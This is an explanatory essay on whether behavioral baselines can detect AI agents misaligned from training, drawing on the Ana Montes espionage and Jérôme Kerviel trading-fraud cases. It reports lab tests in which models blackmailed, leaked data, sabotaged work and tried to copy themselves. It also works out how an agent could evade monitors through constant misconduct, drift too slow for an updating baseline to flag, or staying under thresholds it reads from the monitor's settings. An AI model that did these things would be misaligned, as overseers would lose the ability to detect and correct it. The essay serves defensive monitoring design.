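# Can behavioral baselining catch an AI agent that is misaligned from the start?

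## What a behavioral baseline is and three ways an agent can be misaligned

Behavioral baselining is a technique for detecting misuse of computer systems. Monitoring software records how a user, a machine or a program normally acts, builds a statistical description of that conduct (the baseline) and raises an alert when new activity departs from it. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning, in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1986), gave the method its general form. Denning's premise was that anyone who exploits a system has to use it abnormally, so a monitor can find abuse by looking for abnormal use, without knowing beforehand what form the abuse will take. Security vendors now sell the method as user and entity behavior analytics, a name that the research firm Gartner coined in 2015, according to IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*

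Security teams have only recently begun monitoring AI agents this way. In May 2026, six government cyber agencies from five countries jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which recommends behavioral baselines for agents in operation. But a baseline describes what an agent has already done. If the agent had the wrong goals from the start, there may be no period of honest behavior to build the baseline from.

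### Why a misaligned agent resembles an insider

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI agent as an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight, by using tools, creating files, acting on the web or delegating tasks to other agents. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, connected to outside tools, data sources and a memory. Agents are a security concern because their owners give them permissions, for instance to read mail, change records or approve payments.

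An agent is misaligned when its goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what its developers or deployers intended. This can happen without an attacker. Sometimes the stated goal is a poor substitute for the real one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots. In other cases, the model learns the wrong thing in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Because this kind of error arises in training, the agent already has it when it is deployed.

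*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) is a June memorandum from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. It reduces the security concept of insider risk to two elements: authorized access to information, networks or people, and actions that can do damage. The definition does not require malice, since official US definitions also cover harm through carelessness or mistake.

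Pistillo and colleagues argue that both elements now apply to AI models in government. Models run on classified US military networks, and the Department of War's platform GenAI.mil has passed 1.3 million users. In laboratory tests, models have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere, and some have lied about it afterwards. They add that such behavior in adversarial tests does not necessarily carry over to deployment, but they still want the US government to treat models somewhat like cleared staff, with adversarial testing before use, continuous monitoring during use and a list of behaviors that end a model's access. They also complain that existing insider programs were written for "a person". That may be changing, as SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reported in September that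 the main US government guide on the subject had been revised for the first time since 2020.

The memorandum calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders. This fairly describes the damage an agent could do, but is less accurate about the means available for catching it. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, accepts the analogy but notes that an employer cannot inspect an officer's mind, whereas investigators can study a model's training data, probe its internal activity, copy it and question the copies at scale. Graves also excludes ordinary errors, such as inventing a wrong answer, because they are accuracy problems rather than insider threats.

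The word "insider" covers two situations that are quite different for a baseline detector. The six agencies use it for an agent that an outside attacker has taken over, which has a record of honest behavior from before the takeover. An agent whose training went wrong may have no such record.

### How baselining works

A behavioral baseline is built from a log. In Denning's scheme, each entry has six fields: who acted, what the action was, what it acted on, whether an error occurred, how much of some resource it used, and the time. For an AI agent, an entry might record that agent 12 read one customer file at 09:14 without an error.

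Analysts then choose features, which are quantities they can compute from the log. Denning lists counts of events (such as logins per hour), lengths of time between events, and amounts of a resource used (such as pages printed per day). The detector cannot register a change in behavior that affects none of the chosen features.

Next the software fits a model of normal conduct to a stretch of past activity, called the learning window. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS) (Draft)*, a 2012 revision that the US standards institute never finalized, gives the usual length as days, sometimes weeks. The resulting profile can be static or dynamic. A static profile stays the same until someone orders a new one, so it goes out of date as the work changes. A dynamic profile keeps adjusting as new activity arrives, so it stays current but also absorbs whatever the agent has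 been doing lately.

The software can then score new activity. The simplest score expresses how far today's value lies from the average, in units of the usual variation:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here x is today's value, and the mean and standard deviation come from the learning window. Suppose an agent reads files to answer customer queries. Over ten days it reads 120, 110, 135, 125, 105, 130, 115, 120, 110 and 130 files. The mean is 120 and the standard deviation is 10. On the eleventh day it reads 150 files, so z = (150 − 120) / 10 = 3. On the twelfth it reads 165, so z = 4.5.

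Whether either day raises an alert depends on the threshold. Denning's sample profile uses 4 standard deviations, which in this example means an alert above 160 reads or below 80, so only the twelfth day qualifies. Denning justified this choice with Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution, the chance of a value more than d standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/d², or 6.25% for d = 4. If the daily counts follow a bell curve, the chance is far smaller, about 1 in 16,000. Few teams know how their agents' workload is distributed, so the gap between these figures is a reason to set thresholds using real data.

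Last, a person reviews the alert. A high z means only that the day was unusual. Denning's list of innocent causes includes a change of task, a new skill, typing mistakes and a software update. NIST adds a maintenance job that moves large files once a month and so never appeared in the learning window. Commercial systems try to help the reviewer by weighting anomalies for risk. In IBM's description, a few failed logins score low, while several USB drives together with odd downloads score higher. Even so, NIST observes that analysts often struggle to work out why an alert fired.

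Real detectors combine many features. The NIDES system, which SRI International built in the early 1990s, tracked about 50. Other models use the order of commands or trends over time. Like the z-score, most of them learn what is usual, measure the distance from it, and alert when the distance is large.

### Own history, peers and fixed standards

In the worked example, the monitor compared the agent with its own past. Such an own-history baseline assumes that the agent was honest during the learning window. Suppose that 30 of its 120 daily reads had always been customer records that it copied for no legitimate purpose. Those 30 are included in the mean, so a day with 120 reads scores zero. A dynamic profile also assumes that the agent's recent conduct is honest, because the profile keeps learning from it.

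This is an old worry. Denning warned that profiling individual users gives no protection against those who establish unusual behavior from the start as a cover. In *Next Generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES) Training Course*, Anderson, Frivold and Valdes (1994) wrote that for insiders who misuse their privileges, abuse is "normal".

Denning suggested comparing new users with other users, and Anderson and colleagues likewise proposed group profiles. Instead of assuming that this particular agent was once honest, a peer baseline assumes that most of its peers are honest at the time of the comparison, and that their work is similar enough for a difference to be meaningful. The assumption about honesty is usually reasonable for human staff, since spies rarely make up most of a department. It is harder to justify for agents, because a company may run a hundred of them on one model,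 and all hundred have whatever goals training gave it. If each copies 30 records a day, the peer average includes 30 stolen records.

A fixed standard is a written statement of what the agent may do, which its owner sets without reference to what the agent has done. An example is "Read files in the support folder and nowhere else." Under that rule, the first read of a payroll file is a breach, whether it comes on day 1 or day 300. Whoever writes the rule has to anticipate the harmful act and describe it in terms that a monitor can check. NIST discusses the equivalent for network traffic, where vendors write down how each protocol should behave, and notes that this method misses an attack composed entirely of permitted actions. Similarly, the agent that copies 30 records from the support folder does not break the folder rule.

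The distinction between learned baselines and fixed standards is not always clear. Denning allowed for fixed limits, such as more than ten failed passwords in a short time, which engineers would presumably base on experience with other users. The word "baseline" is also used for both. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends behavioral baselines, and separately advises operators to compare an agent's active objectives with "approved baseline specifications", which are fixed standards set out in a document.

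### Bad goals and bad conduct

Baselines drawn from an agent's own history, its peers or fixed standards all describe conduct, because logs record actions such as file reads and tool calls, not goals. In analyzing how people could lose control of an AI system, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the system's propensity to cause harm from its capability to do so and from the access and opportunity its deployment provides. An agent can have the propensity from its first day and do only useful work for months because the opportunity has not come.

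Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment* offers some experimental evidence that fits this picture. It placed models in simulated companies. In one scenario, which Graves recounts, Claude read in a fictional firm's email that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m., and it threatened to reveal the affair. Most of the 16 models in similar setups showed some tendency to blackmail. Yet the models' behavior depended heavily on the situation. They generally preferred ethical ways to reach their goals and turned to harmful ones when the researchers had closed the others off. Because the scenarios were artificial, we can infer little from them about how often models would behave this way in ordinary deployments.

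An agent that waits before misbehaving is in one respect easier for a baseline detector to catch, because it leaves a long record of honest behavior. When it acts, the detector can find the change if it shows up in the chosen features. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agentic insider threat" along these lines, as an agent that passes its safety tests and diverges only in deployment. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. That follows directly from the definition and leaves open what monitoring after deployment can detect.

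An agent can also act harmfully without a misaligned goal. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an employee asks a patching agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. An alert on that deletion would be correct, but the employee would be at fault.

### Three patterns of misconduct, and three measures of a detector

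An agent that is misaligned from the start can therefore produce several kinds of behavioral record. Besides waiting, it can follow three other patterns that are especially hard for a baseline to detect.

Constant misconduct means harmful acts at a steady rate from the first day, like the 30 copied records in the example above.

Slow drift is conduct that worsens in steps small enough to resemble ordinary variation. Suppose the customer-service agent raises its average by one read a day. Its typical day passes the static profile's limit of 160 after forty days. But a dynamic profile that is recalculated every night from the previous ten days rises with the agent's average, so a typical day is only 5.5 reads above the profile's mean, about half a standard deviation. Denning noted that models of trends over time can detect gradual shifts, but they need more computation.

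A baseline-aware agent knows or infers what the monitor treats as normal and stays within it. In the example, it would hold its total under 160 or save its harmful reads for days when legitimate work is light. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly recognize test prompts as tests. Working out a monitor's threshold goes beyond recognizing a test, but an agent with access to the monitor's settings could read the threshold there. The patterns can overlap, since an agent that knows the baseline may choose to drift slowly.

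Three measures describe how well a detector performs. For example, a detector might score 1,010 agent-days (one agent's activity on one day), 10 harmful and 1,000 harmless, and raise alerts on 8 of the harmful days and 20 of the harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that raise an alert, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of alerts that point to real misconduct, here 8 of 28, or about 29%. A lower alert threshold can catch more harmful days but also raise more false alarms. Precision falls as misconduct becomes rarer, even when the detector stays the same.

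## Ana Montes, a spy before the first day of work

Ana Montes is a well-documented human example of constant misconduct. She worked for Cuban intelligence throughout her sixteen years as an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the military. The main public account is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). Much of it is based on what Montes told debriefers after her arrest, under a plea agreement that required her to cooperate truthfully and take polygraph (lie detector) tests.

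### Recruited before she was hired

In 1984 Montes was a paralegal at the Justice Department. As a graduate student at Johns Hopkins, she had come to regard US support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua as an outrage. A fellow student who was working for Cuba introduced her to a Cuban intelligence officer, and over dinner in New York that December she agreed to help. In March 1985 she traveled secretly to Cuba through Madrid and Prague. In *Book Review: Queen of Cuba*, a review of the FBI agent Peter Lapp's memoir, the former CIA counterintelligence official Mark Kelton writes that she learned there to receive encrypted radio messages and to beat a polygraph.

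Montes applied to DIA in June 1985 and started on September 30. During plea negotiations, her lawyer said the Cubans had steered her there, though Montes always denied it. Her former supervisors at the Justice Department praised her, and DIA's security staff raised no objection. Unlike the CIA and the National Security Agency, DIA did not give applicants a polygraph, and Montes knew this.

### What she did at work

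Montes was very good at her official job. She earned awards and consistently high ratings, and colleagues called her the "Queen of Cuba". She worked first on El Salvador, then on Nicaragua from 1990, and took over the Cuba portfolio in February 1993.

Montes decided early on never to take a classified document out of the building, because guards searched bags at random. Instead, she memorized what she read and wrote notes from memory. In Lapp's account, as Kelton relates it, she memorized three things every day that she thought the Cubans needed to know. If she did this 240 working days a year, the total would be more than 11,000 items over her career. She also believed that DIA could trace her computer use, so she searched only for topics she could explain as part of her work, and she told the Cubans she would not go after material outside her area. Every two or three weeks, usually on a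 weekend, she met a handler at a restaurant near a Washington subway station.

Montes still did severe damage. Current and former intelligence officials said she had compromised essentially every method the United States used to watch the Castro government, according to a Washington Post report that Stars and Stripes carried in 2022.

The security measures probably limited how much Montes could take. The Inspector General found no evidence that she ever carried classified material out, and suggested that DIA's warnings about computer monitoring may have deterred her from downloading it. The measures also meant that she left very little for a monitor to find.

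### Suspicions and identification

Several people had doubts about her. A background investigation that ended in June 1986, nine months after she started, raised questions about her trustworthiness. One official suggested that her opposition to US policy in Nicaragua made her disloyal. Montes replied that a citizen has the right to disagree with her government. Security staff consulted the personnel office and DIA's lawyers, and nobody took formal action. In 1991 she admitted that she had given false information when she applied. A reviewer noted her tendency to "twist the truth" but renewed her access, partly because the lie was six years old. She also passed a polygraph.

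The most serious warning came from a coworker in April 1996. That February, Cuban fighters had shot down two planes belonging to a Florida exile group. The day before, Montes had arranged for US officials to debrief a group of Americans who had just toured Cuba, and a representative of the organization behind the tour then told the press that Washington shared the blame. The coworker suspected that Cuban intelligence had orchestrated these events with her help. He had also heard that, during the crisis, she took a phone call at the Pentagon, became agitated and left at 8 p.m. instead of 10. A DIA investigator interviewed her that November, found her answers satisfactory and could not substantiate the allegation. A routine reinvestigation that ended in March 1997 found no cause for concern.

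The coworker's report is the closest thing in the case to an anomaly alert. He was right that Montes was a Cuban agent, but the investigator closed the matter because every fact he could check had an innocent explanation. If a detector had flagged the same events, its reviewer would have followed the same reasoning.

Information from the Cuban side finally exposed Montes. Kelton explains that defectors' information enabled the FBI to read a few dozen radio messages that Cuban intelligence had sent to its agents in 1996 and 1997. The messages described an unidentified agent who had bought a Tandy laptop, visited the US base at Guantanamo and used a computer system called SAFE. The FBI at first thought the agent worked for the CIA and was a man, since the Cubans used the name Sergio, but SAFE was a DIA system. In September 2000 DIA investigators began to focus on Montes, and on October 13 they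 presented the FBI with evidence that she fit the description.

FBI agents then followed her and filmed her using pay phones while she had a cellphone in her purse. They arrested her on September 21, 2001, when DIA was about to assign her to a team with access to bombing plans for Afghanistan. She received a 25-year sentence and left prison in January 2023, according to OnCuba News' *Heroes, moles and villains on the case of Ana Belén Montes*. One Defense Department counterintelligence official told the Inspector General that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky."

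### What a behavioral baseline would have recorded

The published record does not show that DIA ran a behavioral baseline on Montes, so we can only reconstruct how one would have performed. Suppose the agency had logged every analyst's searches, documents opened, downloads, printing and hours, and had learned each person's normal pattern from the first 30 days.

A baseline built from Montes's own history in the fall of 1985 would have described a trainee, because she spent much of her first year in training and waiting for full access. When she got that access in February 1986, she presumably began reading much more, which would have raised alerts for any new analyst. More alerts would probably have followed when she switched to analyzing a different country in 1990 and 1993, and when she spent two weeks at the Pentagon in 1996. Each alert would have had a true and innocent explanation. Between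 those dates, the detector would have flagged little. When Montes read a document for both DIA and Havana, the log showed one ordinary entry. She then memorized the contents and passed them on in a restaurant, neither of which the log recorded.

A peer baseline would have rested on a sounder assumption, since nothing suggests that many of DIA's other Latin America analysts were working for Cuba. But her searches stayed within her portfolio and would have resembled those of other specialists. She did stand out for working long hours, seldom leaving her desk, avoiding office parties and producing unusually good work. An alert based on these traits would have pointed only to an ambitious, unsociable analyst, and DIA surely had several. The comparison group would also have been small, because few people do the same work as an agency's leading Cuba expert.

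The content of her reports might have been more revealing. Colleagues later recalled that some of her judgments favored the Castro government, but at the time they took this for honest disagreement. A monitor that compared analysts' conclusions might have detected the same slant, but reviewers would have had the same trouble telling it from honest disagreement.

Montes therefore had two separate protections against a baseline, because her conduct was steady and its harmful part went unrecorded. She was also somewhat baseline-aware, although she only guessed at the monitoring, whereas Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Russia, knew his employer's methods. An AI agent cannot meet a handler in person as Montes did, so whatever it sends out has to leave through an output or a tool call, which its operator can log. The log may still not help if the harmful content is inside a message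 that the agent was allowed to send.

### Why a test for change cannot find constant misconduct

A baseline built from an employee's own history would have had trouble catching someone like Montes, even if every harmful act had left a log entry. Such a baseline detects changes in behavior, and an employee who has stolen at the same rate since the first day gives it no change to detect.

A very simple test might raise an alert when an analyst opens more documents today than on any of the previous 99 days. If her daily counts are independent and always follow the same distribution, each of the 100 days is equally likely to have the highest count, so the chance of an alert today is 1 in 100, ignoring ties. That chance is the same for an honest analyst who opens an average of 40 documents a day and a spy who opens an average of 60, including 20 for Havana.

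More elaborate tests have the same limitation. Their designers choose a maximum false positive rate, α, and set the threshold so that someone whose conduct has not changed triggers an alert with a probability of at most α. Someone whose misconduct is constant has not changed either, so the probability of detecting them is also at most α. An alarm that rang at random with probability α would do just as well. Collecting more data does not help, because there is no change to find. If one analyst in 1,000 is a spy and everyone triggers alerts at the same rate, about one alert in 1,000 will point to a spy.

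This argument applies only to comparisons with an agent's own past behavior. A peer baseline could reveal the spy's 20 extra documents if honest colleagues doing similar work average 40, and a fixed standard could forbid them.

The argument also requires the whole distribution to stay the same, including the timing and order of events, and people are rarely that regular. Montes changed subjects twice and worked with a series of handlers. Such irregularities are of limited help to a detector, because a change in legitimate work raises alerts unrelated to the spying, and a change in the spying is visible only if it affects a feature the detector measures.

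### When the learning window is clean

Misconduct can have a constant rate and still be absent from the learning window, provided it is rare. Suppose that harmful acts happen at random and independently of each other, at an average rate of r per day, and that the window lasts W days. The expected number of acts in the window is rW. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for events of this kind, the chance that the window contains none is:

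P(clean window) = e^(−rW)

At one act per 100 days, a 30-day window has an rW of 0.3 and about a 74% chance of being clean. At one act a day, rW is 30 and the chance is about 1 in 10 trillion. A longer window gives a better picture of normal work but is less likely to be clean. At one act per 100 days, the chance falls to 41% for a 90-day window and to less than 3% for a full year.

The formula overestimates the chance of a clean window when the acts follow a schedule. If Montes met her handler at least every three weeks, any 30-day window from her established routine would contain a meeting. If she memorized documents every working day, even a one-week window would include spying. Her first month at DIA may have been cleaner because she had so little access, but for the same reason it would have been a poor guide to her later work.

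Even after a clean baseline window, the monitor can detect a harmful act only if it stands out. The customer-service agent in the earlier example averages 120 file reads a day, with a standard deviation of 10. If it copies 30 extra records on one day in 100, that day's total will typically be 150 reads, so z = 3, which is below Denning's threshold of 4. If it copies 50 extra records, the total will typically be 170, so z = 5 and the monitor raises an alert.

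Suppose one such 170-read day falls inside a 30-day learning window. It raises the mean to about 122 and the standard deviation to about 13.4, so the next 170-read day scores only 3.6 and goes unnoticed. Engineers can reduce this effect by using medians, because extreme values affect medians less than means. Google has tested how much contamination its own insider detector, Facade, tolerates.

### How long known spies lasted

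The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research office, keeps a database of Americans who have committed espionage and related offenses. Herbig (2017) used this database to study 209 people, grouped by when they began, in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*. "Intercepted" refers to people the authorities stopped before they passed anything on.

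| Began | People | Intercepted | Under 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 9% | 20% | 34% | 37% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 39% | 13% | 22% | 26% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 28% | 21% | 33% | 18% |

Herbig considers the steady fall in the share of long careers, from 37% to 18%, heartening for counterespionage. The fall may partly be an artifact, because the data cover only known offenders, and those who began recently have had less time to build long careers or be discovered. Someone who started in 2012 could not have reached five years by 2015, and the table omits anyone who started in 1995 and was still spying undetected twenty years later.

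The figures are also a weak guide to how well employers monitor their staff. The most recent group includes people who leaked to the press or broke export laws, and 44% of its members held no current security clearance. Ten of the 209 passed on classified information they remembered from jobs or access they had already lost, so their former employers had no activity left to monitor.

Many of the interceptions, too, had little to do with conduct at work. The FBI watches the embassies that would-be spies are likely to approach, and in several of the cases Herbig describes, the foreign buyer was an undercover agent. This may help explain an older Defense Security Service finding, reported in Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, that among 148 offenders up to 1998, the authorities had intercepted almost 40% of the volunteers but only 7% of the recruits. A volunteer has to take the risk of finding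 a foreign government to spy for, and Montes already had one when she joined DIA.

### How many intended to spy before they were hired

Montes seems to have been unusual. In *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947–2001*, Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) examined 150 cases and concluded that very few people apply for access to classified information intending to commit espionage, though they give no figure in their summary. About a quarter of the spies had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they decided to spy.

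More recently, New Zealand's security service (NZSIS) similarly observed in *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment* that deliberate insiders often act after a period of pressure or out-of-character behavior. Behavioral baselining is well suited to detecting such people because they have an honest past and their conduct may change before they do harm.

A few others planned ahead. Edward Buchanan, one of the offenders in Herbig's study, was still an Air Force trainee in 1985 when he offered secrets to the East Germans and the Soviets. He had none yet, but he planned to start spying as soon as his clearance came through. John Joungwoong Yai, a Los Angeles businessman who worked for North Korea, tried to get a government job and to place other young Koreans in jobs with access to secrets. Successful cases may be more common than the records show, since investigators found Montes only through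 Cuba's own messages.

Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that security staff should focus more on reassessing experienced employees. They acknowledged that at least six people had gone through screening and kept their clearances while they were spying. The priority still makes sense if most human insiders turn after they are hired.

Few human spies are like Montes, who was already a spy when she started work. Most misaligned AI agents, however, may well be misaligned before they start work, because they are trained before then. The rarity of people like Montes is therefore no reason to expect that misaligned agents will usually have behaved honestly at first.

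## Jérôme Kerviel and positions that grew over three years

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, made small unauthorized bets in 2005 and enormous ones by 2007. Comparing his trades with his earlier ones could have detected this change, whereas Montes's spying hardly changed in sixteen years. Kerviel cost the bank about €4.9 billion. Its controls raised dozens of alerts about his trades, which staff closed one at a time over a year and a half.

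The fullest account is *Mission Green*, a report that Société Générale's internal inspectors completed in May 2008. The bank was seeking damages from Kerviel and had an interest in who was blamed, but the inspectors criticized its managers at length.

### From €10 million to €49 billion

Kerviel's team sold clients turbo warrants, a kind of option that lapses if the price of a share or index crosses a set level. His job was to trade the same shares and indexes to roughly offset the bank's gains and losses on the warrants. His holdings could therefore be large, as long as they were nearly balanced. But he also bet on which way the market would move.

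| Date | Unauthorized position |
|---|---|
| July 2005 | about €10 million in Allianz shares |
| August 2006 | about €140 million in shares |
| January 24, 2007 | €850 million, against the DAX |
| End of February 2007 | €2.6 billion, against the DAX |
| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion, against the DAX |
| July 19, 2007 | more than €30 billion, against the DAX |
| October 31, 2007 | €30 billion, against share indexes |
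| December 31, 2007 | zero in index futures |
| January 18, 2008 | €49 billion, on share indexes rising |

Kerviel bet against the DAX, Germany's main share index, using futures, which are contracts to trade at a fixed price on a later date. He closed out the first large position in August 2007, built a second one in the fall and ended the year with a hidden profit of €1.5 billion. In January 2008 he bet on a rise. The bank lost €6.4 billion selling off that position between January 21 and 23, and the 2007 profit reduced the overall loss to €4.9 billion.

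Kerviel hid a real bet by entering a fictitious trade in the opposite direction. The risk system added the two together and showed a net position close to zero. He canceled each fictitious trade before anyone was due to confirm or settle it, then entered another. The inspectors counted 947 such trades, as well as 115 pairs of fictitious purchases and sales that hid profits or losses. He also forged seven emails to support his explanations.

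Kerviel's managers had grown used to smaller breaches. From late 2004 his first manager tolerated bets that Kerviel opened and closed within a day, although they were not part of his job. In July 2005 the manager noticed an overnight position of about €10 million in Allianz shares and reprimanded him informally, but missed the fictitious trades that went with it. That manager resigned in January 2007 and nobody replaced him for two and a half months. In March Kerviel approved the earnings figures for his own main trading account.

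### The 74 alerts

The inspectors found 74 alerts, which they defined as email exchanges in which control staff had noticed an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. Of these, 39 concerned the fraud directly, 25 were indirectly linked to it, and 10 had no link that the inspectors could establish. All but eight date from 2007. The inspectors concentrated on the controls of 2007 and 2008, so the count is unreliable for earlier years.

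| Control | Alerts | Directly linked to the fraud | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market risk limits | 25 | 2 | Staff blamed recording errors and waited for the figure to return to normal |
| Trading results against the accounts | 13 | 12 | Staff accepted Kerviel's corrections, even improbable ones |
| Traders' records against back-office records | 10 | 9 | Staff did not verify what he told them |
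| Review of account balances | 7 | 0 | Staff checked only that internal data explained the balances |
| Details of new trades | 6 | 3 | Staff did not verify what he told them |
| Accounts of the bank against those of its subsidiaries | 5 | 5 | Staff accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Exposure to trading partners, and capital required | 3 | 3 | Staff closed two, and the third exposed the fraud |
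| Other checks | 5 | 5 | Staff cleared the discrepancy or checked only the invoices |

Most of the alerts went to the middle and back offices, which process and record trades, or to the accounting and risk departments. Some of the anomalies were obvious. In May 2007 staff found a trade due to mature on a Saturday. In June the accounts of the bank and its subsidiary Click Options differed by €1.1 billion on one set of Kerviel's trades and by €0.5 billion on another. In July he booked a €7 billion trade with a placeholder in place of the other party's name. When someone asked about an anomaly, Kerviel typically offered an explanation and canceled or changed the trade. This removed the discrepancy, and staff considered the matter closed.

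A few warnings reached Kerviel's managers. The head of the Delta One desk, two levels above Kerviel, and that manager's own superior learned of anomalies in April and May 2007, but neither reacted. In October the risk department emailed Kerviel's direct manager that the desk was €10 million over its limit because of Kerviel's share positions, and Kerviel answered the email himself. In November the futures exchange Eurex wrote to the bank twice about his trading, including a purchase of 6,000 DAX contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The compliance office passed on Kerviel's explanations, and his manager did nothing.

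### How the bank found out

At the end of 2007 Kerviel was hiding the year's profit behind eight fictitious contracts with Click Options. Because Click Options belonged to the bank, the contracts did not appear in the daily report on how much the bank would lose if a trading partner failed. In early January he changed the partner named in the contracts to Baader, a small German broker. On January 7 the report showed a very large exposure to Baader, and the risk department suspected a mistake. The employee who asked Kerviel about it later admitted that she had not understood his answer. He canceled the contracts on January 9, which removed the exposure, and the risk department closed the case the next day.

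But on January 8 the back office had sent a copy of its data to the accountants who work out how much capital regulators require the bank to hold. Kerviel could not alter that copy. On January 15 the accountants' first results showed that the eight contracts added about €3 billion to the figure used to calculate the capital requirement. Colleagues told the accountants that the contracts no longer existed, but the accountants kept asking, partly because the year-end figures still had to be explained. Kerviel then said the real partner was another bank, and he forged a confirmation. On Saturday, January 19, a manager contacted that bank and learned that the trade was fictitious. By the next day the bank had found the €49 billion position.

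The decisive alert therefore came from a fixed capital rule that did not depend on how Kerviel usually behaved. It concerned the contracts he used to hide his old profits. The much larger bet he was building that month had not raised an alarm.

### Failing to detect and failing to act

The bank's main limit did not measure the quantity that was growing, and its staff did not follow up on the many anomalies that other controls found.

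From January 2007, the desk's main limit was €125 million. It applied to the net position, which Kerviel's fictitious trades kept small. At its peak that summer, his real position was about 240 times the limit. The bank set no limit on gross positions, meaning the total before opposite trades cancel out. It also did not check canceled trades, although counting each trader's cancellations might have exposed him.

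Staff were used to seeing this limit broken, so they gave little weight even to an alert from it. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2012), which heard the criminal appeal, noted that the desk had exceeded the limit on 22% of working days in 2006 and 2007, which is more than once a week on average.

A behavioral baseline could have done better, depending on its features. One that tracked gross futures positions would have flagged Kerviel's €850 million position in January 2007, because it was far larger than any he had held before. Comparing his earnings with those of his peers would have given a less clear result. He declared €25 million from trading on the bank's own account in 2007, which placed him only 15th among 143 traders in his division. The inspectors could trace only about €3 million of that to legitimate work, so the figure was suspicious for his job but unremarkable for the division.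 His main account's cash balance was similar to those of other accounts on the desk, but far larger than that of an account used for similar products in Germany. Both comparisons would have needed peers who did the same work.

The bank's failure to act is better documented. In July 2008 the French banking regulator reprimanded Société Générale and fined it €4 million. In its decision, published in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), the regulator found that control staff gave priority to clearing anomalies, had too little awareness of fraud and were overloaded with routine processing. Control staff were organized by product, and the bank had no profiling system that could show when many anomalies came from one trader. Kerviel exploited this by varying his methods, so he dealt with the same control staff less often.

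Adding up the alerts for each trader would have been an obvious improvement, but it might have produced a long list of traders. After the fraud, inspectors searched the investment bank for others who had used Kerviel's techniques or shown similar warning signs, such as taking little vacation. They examined 315 people and found no other fraud of this kind. The inspectors chose those criteria knowing what Kerviel had done, and they did not report how many alerts each person had accumulated, so ranking people by number of alerts might have worked better.

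Kerviel insisted that his superiors knew what he was doing. If they did, the bank's failure was not one of detection. His superiors denied it, and the bank's inspectors concluded that they had not known the size of his positions. A report quoted by the French news site Mediapart calls his direct superior's ignorance "barely plausible" given the number of alerts.

The courts eventually took the bank's own failings into account. In 2010 a Paris court sentenced Kerviel to five years in prison, two of them suspended, for breach of trust, forgery and entering false data, and ordered him to repay the full loss. The Cour de cassation (2014), France's highest criminal court, upheld the conviction but struck down the damages because, as Le Club des juristes (2016) explains, the appeal court had ignored the bank's faults. A court in Versailles then held Kerviel only partly responsible for the loss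 and set the damages at €1 million, according to an employment ruling by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2018).

### How an updating baseline absorbs slow growth

Kerviel's position against the DAX tripled in about five weeks and then doubled in a month, much too fast to pass for ordinary variation. His pace of trading was steadier. He sold an average of 1,700 DAX contracts per working day from mid-March to late July 2007, according to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008). A dynamic profile of daily trading volume would soon have treated 1,700 contracts as normal, even while his total position kept growing.

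A more patient insider could also keep the daily figure growing without raising an alarm. Many dynamic profiles use an exponentially weighted average, which moves the baseline a fixed fraction of the way toward each new value:

new baseline = (1 − α) × old baseline + α × today's value

With a weight α of 0.05, today's value counts for 5%, and the influence of earlier days gradually fades.

Suppose that an agent's activity rises by d units every day. Each day, the activity moves d further from the baseline, and each night the baseline closes a fraction α of the gap. The gap stops growing when these two movements are equal:

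α × gap = d, so gap = d / α

If the alarm sounds when activity exceeds the baseline by more than k standard deviations (σ), it stays silent as long as d / α is less than kσ, or:

d < αkσ

The customer-service agent from the earlier example reads an average of 120 files a day, with a standard deviation (σ) of 10. With α = 0.05 and k = 3, its daily count can grow by up to 0.05 × 3 × 10 = 1.5 reads each day without triggering the alarm. At just under that rate, the count rises by about 550 over a year, to about 670. The alarm never triggers because the baseline stays just under 30 reads behind, within the threshold of three standard deviations.

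This calculation ignores the day-to-day variation in real counts. With that variation, an agent that drifted at 1.5 reads a day would eventually trigger an alarm about every other day, so it would have to drift more slowly. At 0.5 reads a day, the gap is only 10. If the counts follow a bell curve, the alarm then sounds on about one day in 40, compared with one in 650 for an agent that is not drifting. Each of these alarms looks like a slightly busy day, and after a year the agent is still reading about 180 more files a day than when it started.

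A smaller α makes drift harder to hide. At α = 0.01, the limit falls to 0.3 reads a day, but the baseline takes months to adjust to a legitimate change.

### Keeping a fixed reference and adding up small deviations

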